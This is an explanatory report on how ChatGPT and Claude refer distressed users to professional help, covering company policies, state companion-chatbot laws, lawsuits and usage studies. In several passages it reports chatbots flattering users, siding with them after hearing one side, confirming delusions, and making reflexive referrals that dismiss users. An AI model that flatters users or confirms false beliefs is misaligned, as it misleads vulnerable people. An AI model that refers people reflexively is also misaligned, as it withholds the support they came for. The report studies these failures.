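According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its guidance on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge what the person feels without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful beliefs. OpenAI also added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The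 section has root-level authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it.

In December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* directs the model to encourage these users to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk, and to make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care. If the danger is imminent, the model should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. An August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle relational conversations with teenagers and respond to false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises could affect the quarrel between the sisters, since "she doesn't care if Dad lives or dies" is an unsupported premise.

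Anthropic leaves more to judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude for emotional support, but it wants the replies to show that Claude cares about their having good support elsewhere too.

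When a life is at risk, Claude should by default refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, and businesses that build on Claude cannot switch this off. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with in a particular app, so they can look elsewhere.

Anthropic warns against training Claude to follow a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". It fears that a model that follows the rule even when a referral does not serve the person would learn more broadly to put protecting itself before meeting people's needs. By this reasoning, the reflexive reply to the woman is bad for her and also bad training for the model.

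Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but judgement is harder to check than rule-following. A tester can count how often a chatbot breaks an "always refer" rule. Someone with clinical knowledge has to read the conversations to tell whether it referred people when it should have, and two such readers may disagree. Anthropic concedes that, in general, clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify. It also says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

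### Routes to help inside the products

Both companies also build referrals into the software. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and findahelpline.com elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI has also routed sensitive conversations to models it considers safer and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

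Anthropic uses a classifier, a small model that scans active conversations for signs such as possible suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner appears on Claude's website with ways to reach a person. The helplines come from ThroughLine, whose verified network covers more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*. Because the banner is separate from the reply, Claude can continue the conversation while the user looks at the options.

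Users can also work with Koko, a non-profit that offers free mental health tools, to make a safety plan for difficult moments. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, this takes about five minutes. The plan is anonymous, and Koko does not see the user's conversations. For someone who fears what might happen if they told a professional, the plan is easier to use than a phone number alone. Anthropic notes that it is not a substitute for crisis support.

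These routes all lead to crisis help. They would do little for the woman with months of low mood, who needs an ordinary appointment. A company can keep a list of crisis lines for each country, but it would find it much harder to track which therapists near her are taking new patients and what they charge.

### How well chatbots refer people in tests

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October 2025. The update was meant to help the model recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%.

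This is a large improvement, but a relative figure does not show how often the model still fails. If half of its replies were inadequate before, between 10% and 18% still would be, and if 5% were, between 1% and 2% still would be. OpenAI also defined the desired behaviour itself, and its grading, like its estimates of how many users are in distress, is part of the company's own monitoring.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested Claude. Claude gave crisis resources when users signalled self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a serious mental health emergency, but it was less consistent on the other sensitive subjects that teenagers bring up. The testers concluded that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. They recommended that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, although Anthropic offers Claude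 only to adults.

The two kinds of result are compatible because an explicit statement about suicide is easier to recognise than a teenager's remark that she has stopped eating lunch with anyone, and people disagree less about the right response to it. High scores on crisis messages are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles ordinary cases, where a referral might come months too late.

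Long conversations are another difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that help ChatGPT notice risk building up through subtle or changing cues. OpenAI evidently thought the earlier system missed some of these cues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree inappropriately more often after a long personal conversation, which is another reason to expect worse replies late in a chat, though they did not test referrals.

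A chatbot can fail in two ways that scores from single messages don't measure. It may miss a danger that no single message reveals, or it may respond worse to a plain statement because of the conversation before it. To test for the first failure, researchers would have to spread the information in the woman's message about feeling flat over many messages, so that only someone who remembered the earlier ones would see a pattern. To test for the second, they could send her original message once at the start of a chat and once after sixty friendly exchanges, and compare the replies.

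The LessWrong post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* lists proposals by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He suggests nudging people into new chats, asking follow-up questions less readily and keeping support staff on call to step in. A new chat removes the accumulated text that may be distorting the replies, but it also removes the evidence that something has been wrong for weeks, unless the chatbot's memory preserves it.

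### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring sued OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025), alleging that the company bears responsibility for his death. Other suits make related claims, including that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson wrote in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (September 2026) that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs were still filing cases over self-harm, violence and emotional dependency. A complaint gives one side's account, and filing it does not prove its claims.

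To hold a company responsible, a court will usually have to consider what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently. This resembles the question about displacement, but it concerns one person, about whom there may be a lot of evidence. Chat records can show whether the chatbot made a referral, what it wrote afterwards and whether the user came back, but not what the user would have done after a better reply.

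The cases also raise the question of how far a company should go when a referral has no effect. Axios reported that, at the time of the first suit, ChatGPT directed people with suicidal intent to crisis hotlines, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement because of privacy. By May 2026, OpenAI was also talking about connecting people with someone they trust when needed. A friend might be able to help a person who would never call a hotline. But if users believe the chatbot may contact somebody, those who most fear the consequences of speaking may stop mentioning suicide.

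### What the laws require

California's SB 243 was the first broad state law on companion chatbots for minors, and much of it protects adults too. Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026. The table draws on Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
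| Who is covered | Operators of chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship | Operators of systems designed to simulate a relationship, which remember users, raise emotional topics unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue | Operators of chatbots that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship |
| Telling adults that it is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would think it human | Always, at the start and every three hours |
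| Reminding minors | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start and every hour |
| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer them to a crisis service | Give the contact details and a link for 988, and intervene further if they continue | Refer them to a crisis service; eating disorders count as self-harm |
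| Publishing and reporting | Publish the protocol; from July 2027, also report the yearly number of referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Publish the protocol and the yearly number of referrals | Publish the protocol and the yearly number of referrals |

All three laws exempt customer service software, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. It is less clear whether they cover general-purpose chatbots. Gluck thinks that the broad definitions in California and Washington may cover them even if companionship is not their main purpose. Oregon's definition is narrower, and a company could argue that ChatGPT was not designed to simulate a relationship, even if the woman's evenings with it have come to resemble one.

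Oregon comes closest to regulating what happens after a referral. Operators must use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot intervenes further when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. The law does not define further intervention, so it might mean making a second, more personal suggestion or bringing in a human member of staff. Users can sue under all three laws, and damages in Oregon are $1,000 per violation, according to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), an overview by the law firm Orrick.

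New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users who show signs of either to crisis services, and tell users clearly and regularly that they are talking to an AI. Tobey and colleagues note that of the twelve states with companion laws, only New York and Rhode Island add no special protections for minors.

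Illinois's law is one of at least eight that cover only chatbots designed for mental health care or presented as able to provide it. These laws restrict companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional or as a provider of licensed care. Tennessee's has applied since July 2026. Such restrictions may protect people from false credentials, but they may not cover a general chatbot that makes no such claim, and they do not in themselves require a chatbot to refer anyone to a therapist.

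Hawaii's companion law is already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island follow in 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, find that all twelve share a basic structure, with a short set of duties towards every user and further protections for minors. Some go further in ways that matter for referral:

- Colorado and Georgia, like Oregon, require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.
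- Colorado also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence, or isolation from real-world support, in replies to minors. The attorney general's draft rules would take into account how well a company tests and monitors its safeguards, and the public can comment on them until 26 October 2026.
- Colorado restricts chatbots from posing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers as well as therapists.
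- Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that it might offer them mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

The woman's message about feeling flat would trigger none of the crisis duties in the table, because she mentions neither suicide nor self-harm. A chatbot could talk to her every evening for a year without suggesting a doctor and still comply with them. This limit may be sensible, because a legislature can require a hotline number after an explicit statement about suicide but would struggle to define the point at which low mood calls for an appointment.

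California, Oregon and Washington require companies to count the referrals they issue. The count can't show how many people called or whether anyone answered, because the calls happen outside the chat. A company would report a high number if its software showed the hotline to anyone who typed "I'm dying of embarrassment", while one whose chatbot persuaded a few hundred people to see a doctor might report almost none.

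### Should chatbots refer people more often?

The case for more referrals is that missing a needed one may lead to a death, while an unnecessary one takes a few seconds to read and perhaps irritates the user. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found that some people have no support except AI. For them, a chatbot may be the only likely source of a suggestion to see a doctor.

An invented example shows what a more sensitive system might cost. Suppose that 100 people in 100,000 conversations are in danger.

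| Setting | People in danger who get a referral | Others who get one |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 90 | 999 |
| Sensitive: catches 97%, wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 97 | 4,995 |

The sensitive setting reaches seven more people in danger but sends almost 4,000 more referrals to people who are not. Whether a chatbot should refer this often depends on how a referral affects people who don't need it. The extra referrals seem worthwhile if each is a small banner above a conversation that continues, but much worse if each ends the conversation, because thousands of people would lose the support they came for and might learn not to mention their feelings.

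A referral can feel like rejection. If someone who uses AI to avoid burdening other people finally writes about her low mood and the chatbot immediately sends her elsewhere, she may take it as proof that she is too much even for a machine. Users have objected to milder interventions; according to *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, people hated it when OpenAI began routing sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5. The routing may still have been right, since people can dislike a reply that helps them, but a safeguard cannot protect users who leave for a less careful chatbot.

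A referral can also point someone to care they can't get. Some people use AI because they can't afford professional help, and telling them to see a therapist repeats advice they have already had to reject. The chatbot would do better to ask what is stopping them. If the problem is money, it could look for a low-cost clinic or help them prepare for a single visit to a family doctor. If they fear being sent to hospital, it could explain what usually happens at a first appointment.

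These objections apply much more to frequent reflexive referrals than to frequent good ones. Crisis guidance is consistent with this. In a document on its safeguards, Anthropic says Claude is designed to stay supportive while encouraging contact with people, and cites approaches to crisis intervention that aim to reduce isolation. Ending the chat as soon as someone mentions distress would remove one contact before the person had made another.

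Still, support that continues indefinitely can become a reason not to seek professional help. If the woman has agreed five times to ring the doctor and hasn't done it, another warm conversation about her day may make it easier to keep putting off the call. A friend might offer to sit beside her while she rings. A chatbot could suggest that she ring now, before they talk about anything else, and by then it may be worth doing so even if she finds the conversation less comforting.

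### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

Many of the new laws also require chatbots to state that they are not human, in some cases every hour. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that this could backfire. Their main worry, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Such a notice may mostly remind lonely people that they are alone.

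They also doubt that reminding users a chatbot isn't human prevents attachment. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that many people choose a chatbot because it isn't human and so, they believe, won't judge or tease them. These users learn nothing from the reminder, and it might even encourage them to reveal more. The researchers worry that such disclosures lack the protection they would have with a doctor or a lawyer, according to the public radio station WUWM.

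The argument is reasonable, but it is not based on a trial. Laestadius says current evidence does not support the idea that reminders prevent attachment, but that does not show that reminders do harm. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which an AI label did not make replies less persuasive, gives her some indirect support. But it tested only one label on one reply, and the researchers did not select participants for loneliness.

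The two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to MSUToday (2026). Researchers could compare lonely adults in Washington and Oregon, where the laws differ. From January 2027, a lonely adult in Washington will see a reminder every three hours, while one in Oregon may see none if the chatbot is obviously a machine. Researchers would need to start measuring loneliness and dependence before the laws take effect, and to allow for other differences between the laws and for companies that show everyone the strictest version.

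A reminder could also partly serve as a referral. "You are talking to an AI" gives the woman no next step. Asking whether she had managed to ring the doctor would remind her just as clearly that she can get help elsewhere, and she would be less likely to take it as a dismissal.

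## What monitoring has reported

Most current figures on troubling conversations come from the companies that run the chatbots, though state laws will soon produce yearly counts of referrals. "Monitoring" can mean testing a chatbot before release, automatically classifying real conversations, or following people over time. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether ChatGPT was drawing the woman with the sister away from other people.

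| Kind of monitoring | What it would involve | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Sending a new model invented messages like hers and scoring the replies | Whether the new model replies worse than the old one | Problems nobody wrote a test for, and any effect on people |
| Automated classification | Having software label a large sample of real chats | How often users write things like "you're all I have" | Whatever users don't write down |
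| Studies that follow people | Asking her every few weeks whom she talks to and whether she sees a counsellor | Changes in her life outside the chat | Rare problems, unless the study is very large |

Only a test before release can stop a faulty model from reaching users. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, and standard benchmarks missed the selective harm in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Classification covers far more people than any trial. If 0.15% of users show a sign in a given week, a trial of 1,000 people would include one or two of them.

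### OpenAI's estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble.

| Area | What OpenAI counted | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a related mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | For users, explicit signs of possible planning or intent; for messages, also implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
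| Emotional reliance | Signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If these percentages had not changed, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would have shown each of the other two kinds of sign. We can't add the three numbers because some people show more than one kind.

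We also can't tell from a weekly share how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed heightened attachment every week, but 7.8% if they were different people each week. The difference matters because dependence lasts, and someone counted in only one week may just have had a desperate evening.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides that define each area. The guide on emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment is close to dependence, but the software can only assess what people write. It might count a user who typed "I've stopped seeing my friends because I'd rather talk to you", but it would miss a user who had stopped seeing friends and never mentioned it.

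Her message about feeling flat since March would probably fall outside all three areas. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and their symptoms are intense. It reasoned that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form of depression. The estimates therefore leave out much of the ordinary low mood that people might delay seeing a doctor about.

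### How OpenAI graded its improvements

OpenAI published the estimates together with the results of its October update to GPT-5. It measured the change in three ways.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in inadequate replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
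| Adequate replies in an automated test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Adequate replies in the same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. A score of 97% in the automated test means that 97% of the replies followed OpenAI's guide. Given this disagreement among clinicians, any one of them might well approve of fewer.

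The clinicians also found much less improvement than the automated tests measured. On emotional reliance, inadequate replies fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, a drop of 94%, while the clinicians found a drop of 42%. The baselines differ, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model was likely to do especially well on tests based on them. The clinicians' result is probably the safer guide to how much the replies improved.

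OpenAI cautioned that it built the tests from difficult cases, so their error rates don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also said that its prevalence estimates could change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, and that later measurements might not be comparable. A future estimate of 0.10% for emotional reliance could therefore mean either that fewer people had become attached or that OpenAI had rewritten its guide.

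The February update described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it contained no new prevalence estimates. In October, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

### How often people bring personal matters to Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports broader counts of personal use, drawn from an initial set of about 4.5 million conversations. Staff analysed them with Clio, a program that summarises and groups conversations so that people can study patterns without reading individual chats. They removed tasks such as writing stories and kept conversations in which someone sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay for emotional reasons.

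That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, although some long counselling chats turned into companionship. Claude resisted something the user wrote or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. It often referred people to professionals in conversations about counselling.

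Users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic was reassured to find no clear downward spirals, but pointed out that people often describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. The measure also can't distinguish help from flattery. The woman's messages would become more positive whether Claude helped her understand her sister or told her that her sister was a monster.

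Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a different category, chats in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, the user sought such guidance.

The rise from 2.9% to 6% does not show that personal use doubled. The 6% figure includes questions about careers and money that may not be emotional. It also counts each user once, which reduces the influence of people who open dozens of programming chats a week.

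Another Claude model graded the guidance conversations for sycophancy. It checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A common fault in relationship conversations was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

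Users objected to something Claude had written in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with such an objection and in 9% of those without one. The difference suggests that the woman's complaint about the remark on her sister's exhaustion could make later flattery more likely. It isn't proof, because people may object most in the kinds of conversation where Claude already tends to flatter.

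Anthropic used the findings to write fictional relationship scenarios for training. It then had newer models continue real conversations in which an earlier version had flattered the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data, because other things had changed between the models. Classifying real chats still helped the company find a specific weakness that a survey of users would probably not have revealed.

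### Conversations that could lead users astray

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a week of Claude conversations from December 2025 for disempowerment. They consider someone disempowered if that person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show any of this directly, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

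The study started with 1.5 million conversations. One model screened out those with almost no relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential harm and four conditions that might make harm more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate rates of severe cases.

| What the model rated | A severe case | Frequency |
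|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distortion of value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distortion of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
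| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | The user submits to Claude completely | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, so it pulls the average down. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships became no safer.

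The ratings are also less certain than they may appear. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever a human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate", and would never find a severe case. The researchers say that their results should not be read as precise estimates.

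About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then returned to say it didn't sound like them. These counts are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

Among users with moderate or severe attachment, the most common role they gave Claude was substitute therapist. Among users with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter had no working support from other people, because it was absent, estranged or rejected. Most had some support, but with gaps. One group of summaries includes people who dismissed therapy because it had not helped in years. Without Claude, they might have found a better therapist or given up on therapy anyway.

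### What the thumbs-up data add

Sharma and colleagues also applied their ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly.

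This is some of the best field evidence that user signals can favour mirroring, because it comes from people judging their own conversations. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

The researchers then checked whether this preference carried over into a reward model. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies in which Claude takes over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies by their scores from a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A bias in users' ratings therefore need not reach the finished chatbot if the developer trains on other signals, though this reward model did little to reduce disempowering replies.

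In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not separate several possible explanations. Chatbots may be making people more dependent, or users may have become more willing to discuss private matters. The sample may also have changed, because as models make fewer mistakes in ordinary work, people have fewer reasons to press thumbs-down on a failed spreadsheet, and personal conversations then make up a larger share of those rated.

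### What system cards measure

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests in its first card to cover these subjects used cases that existing models did not yet handle well. According to OpenAI, one of them checks that a model does not produce forbidden content when a user may be delusional, psychotic or manic. A reply could pass that test without suggesting that the person see a doctor.

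OpenAI released its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use, including serious cases in which the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. That would help someone whose trouble shows only over many messages. But "more safely" covers many subjects besides mental health, so we cannot tell from this claim whether Astra makes people less reliant on it or flatters them less.

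Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers whether the model acts as its developers intend. The revised text states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The same caution applies to tests of personal conversations, because real users will bring millions of quarrels that nobody imagined when inventing a hundred to test.

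Anthropic's cards group the relevant tests under user well-being. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well on them as Opus 4.8. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and said it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website.

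The June result is a good reason to repeat such tests with every model, since a more capable model can be worse at this. The remedy would not automatically benefit people who use other companies' apps built on the same model, because those companies write their own system prompts. Anthropic said it was working on a correction in training for later models.

Each company writes its own tests, so nobody can use these cards to rank ChatGPT against Claude. Other developers' chatbots are even harder to assess. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an independent audit from April 2026, found little clarity about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users and named only a few reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as exceptions. If that is right, Google, Meta and xAI had published no comparable counts of reliance or distress by then.

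### How definitions change the count

In August 2026, McBain, Zhang and colleagues published *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. The study measured 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat by two definitions. A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four features: how central mental health was, how far the user sought help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe the distress was.

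| Definition | What a conversation needed | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | A real, identifiable person who explicitly sought help with a psychological problem | 1,317 | 0.21% |
| Expansive | At least some mental health content, whoever it concerned | 30,394 | 4.90% |

The second figure is 23 times the first. A student's request for an essay on depression could meet the expansive definition but not the conservative one. The woman's first message about her sister might meet neither, because she wrote about a quarrel and did not ask for help with her mood.

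McBain and colleagues propose that future reports divide conversations into tiers, each with its own checks:

- **Crisis or high-risk conversations** call for reliable detection and a way to escalate.
- **Clinically framed conversations**, in which people seek help with a mental health problem, call for checks on accuracy, clinical suitability and referrals.
- **Broad emotional or interpersonal conversations** may call for attention to emotional dependence and to whether replies suit the user's age.

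Under this scheme, the woman might begin in the broad tier, move to the clinical tier when she asks about months of low mood, and never reach the crisis tier. A company that published only its crisis figures would leave her out. The tiers would also make it easier to see whether two companies' figures differ because of their chatbots or because of their definitions. The researchers did not test whether reporting by tier improves anyone's health.

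Surveys give much higher figures because they count people over longer periods. In RAND's second survey, almost a fifth of young Americans had at some point asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but McBain and colleagues found that only about 3% did so at least weekly. Survey estimates of mental health use among AI users also vary, from 3% to 70% in a review cited by *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*.

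### Why rare signs are hard to count

Software makes mistakes even when the definition is perfect, and these mistakes matter most when what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week, and 1,500 of them, or 0.15%, show signs of suicidal intent. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of these people it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

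| | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| People with signs whom it flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other people whom it flags | 9,985 | About 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.13% | 0.23% |

For a prevalence p, a sensitivity s and a specificity c, the share of correct flags is

s · p / ( s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p) )

A classifier that correctly classifies 99% of unaffected people can still be wrong in seven of every eight flags, because unaffected people far outnumber affected ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

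A company can correct its total for these errors if it knows them. If f is the share of users flagged, the estimated prevalence is

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The correction depends heavily on the specificity, c. If specificity is 99.9%, the number of flags in the right-hand column implies a prevalence of 0.15%. If it is 99.8%, the same number of flags implies a prevalence of only 0.04%. OpenAI's October post did not give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for its estimates.

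Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of human labelling. If reviewers checked 370 unaffected conversations and found no false alarms, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.8%, five times the prevalence in the example.

McBain and colleagues validated their classifier on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. If none of the 620,699 conversations had concerned mental health, a classifier with a specificity of exactly 95% would still have flagged about 31,000 of them. Under the expansive definition, the classifier flagged 30,394. Most of those were probably not false alarms, because the specificity is an estimate from a small sample, and the accuracy check used a simple yes-or-no label that may not match the expansive definition. But the possible error is as large as the estimate. The published margin of 4.84–4.95% covers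 only sampling error, so it greatly understates the uncertainty in the 4.90% figure.

False alarms are tolerable in a yearly total if the company can correct for them, but they matter much more if the software acts on each flag. In February, OpenAI announced a feature that would notify someone the user has chosen when the user may need support. If software with the accuracy in the left-hand column sent such notices without further checks, 88% of them would alarm a friend or relative about someone who had shown no sign of suicidal intent.

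### What conversation logs leave out

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot every evening for five months and then stops. She may have started seeing a counsellor, made up with her sister, switched to another company's chatbot or become too ill to write, and the log would look the same in each case. Unless she comes back and tells the company, it cannot learn whether she saw a professional, what happened after she left, or what she would have done without the chatbot.

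In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people said they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The other 78% may have done so without mentioning it. Some users told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, which suggests that Claude was not displacing professional help for them. Judging displacement requires knowing whether Claude changed anyone's mind and whom people would have asked instead, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show either.

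Anthropic says its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users across many conversations. A company that did so could notice that the man with the headaches had asked the same question on ninety evenings. But it would have to keep and connect far more information about his health than it needs to judge one reply, so better monitoring would somewhat reduce his privacy.

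Outside researchers could check some of the companies' work without reading private chats. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions and rating scales so that other developers can apply them to their own chatbots. A company could also let independent researchers run an agreed classifier on its systems and take away only the totals and the results of a check against human ratings. Such audits could use the tiers proposed by McBain and colleagues as common categories. Regulators could then compare companies, which they can't do using referral counts that each company produces by its own rules.

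Such an audit would make the counts more trustworthy but would still provide no information about appointments. To learn about outcomes, researchers have to contact people. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews with users who have received guidance and, in its summary of the disempowerment study, also calls for randomised trials. Interviewers could ask the woman whether she rang the doctor and what she had planned to do before the chatbot replied. She could only guess what she would have done without the chatbot's reply, but a guess made a week later is better than one made a year later.

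In a stronger study, researchers would ask users for permission to link their chats with their medical appointments. They could then randomly assign some users to a version that suggests a specific first appointment sooner, and compare how many in each group see a doctor within a year. Companies already run A/B tests on usage and ratings, so they have most of the tools needed. Recruitment would be the hard part, because people who use a chatbot to avoid telling anyone about their troubles are among the least likely to let a researcher read their chats and medical records.
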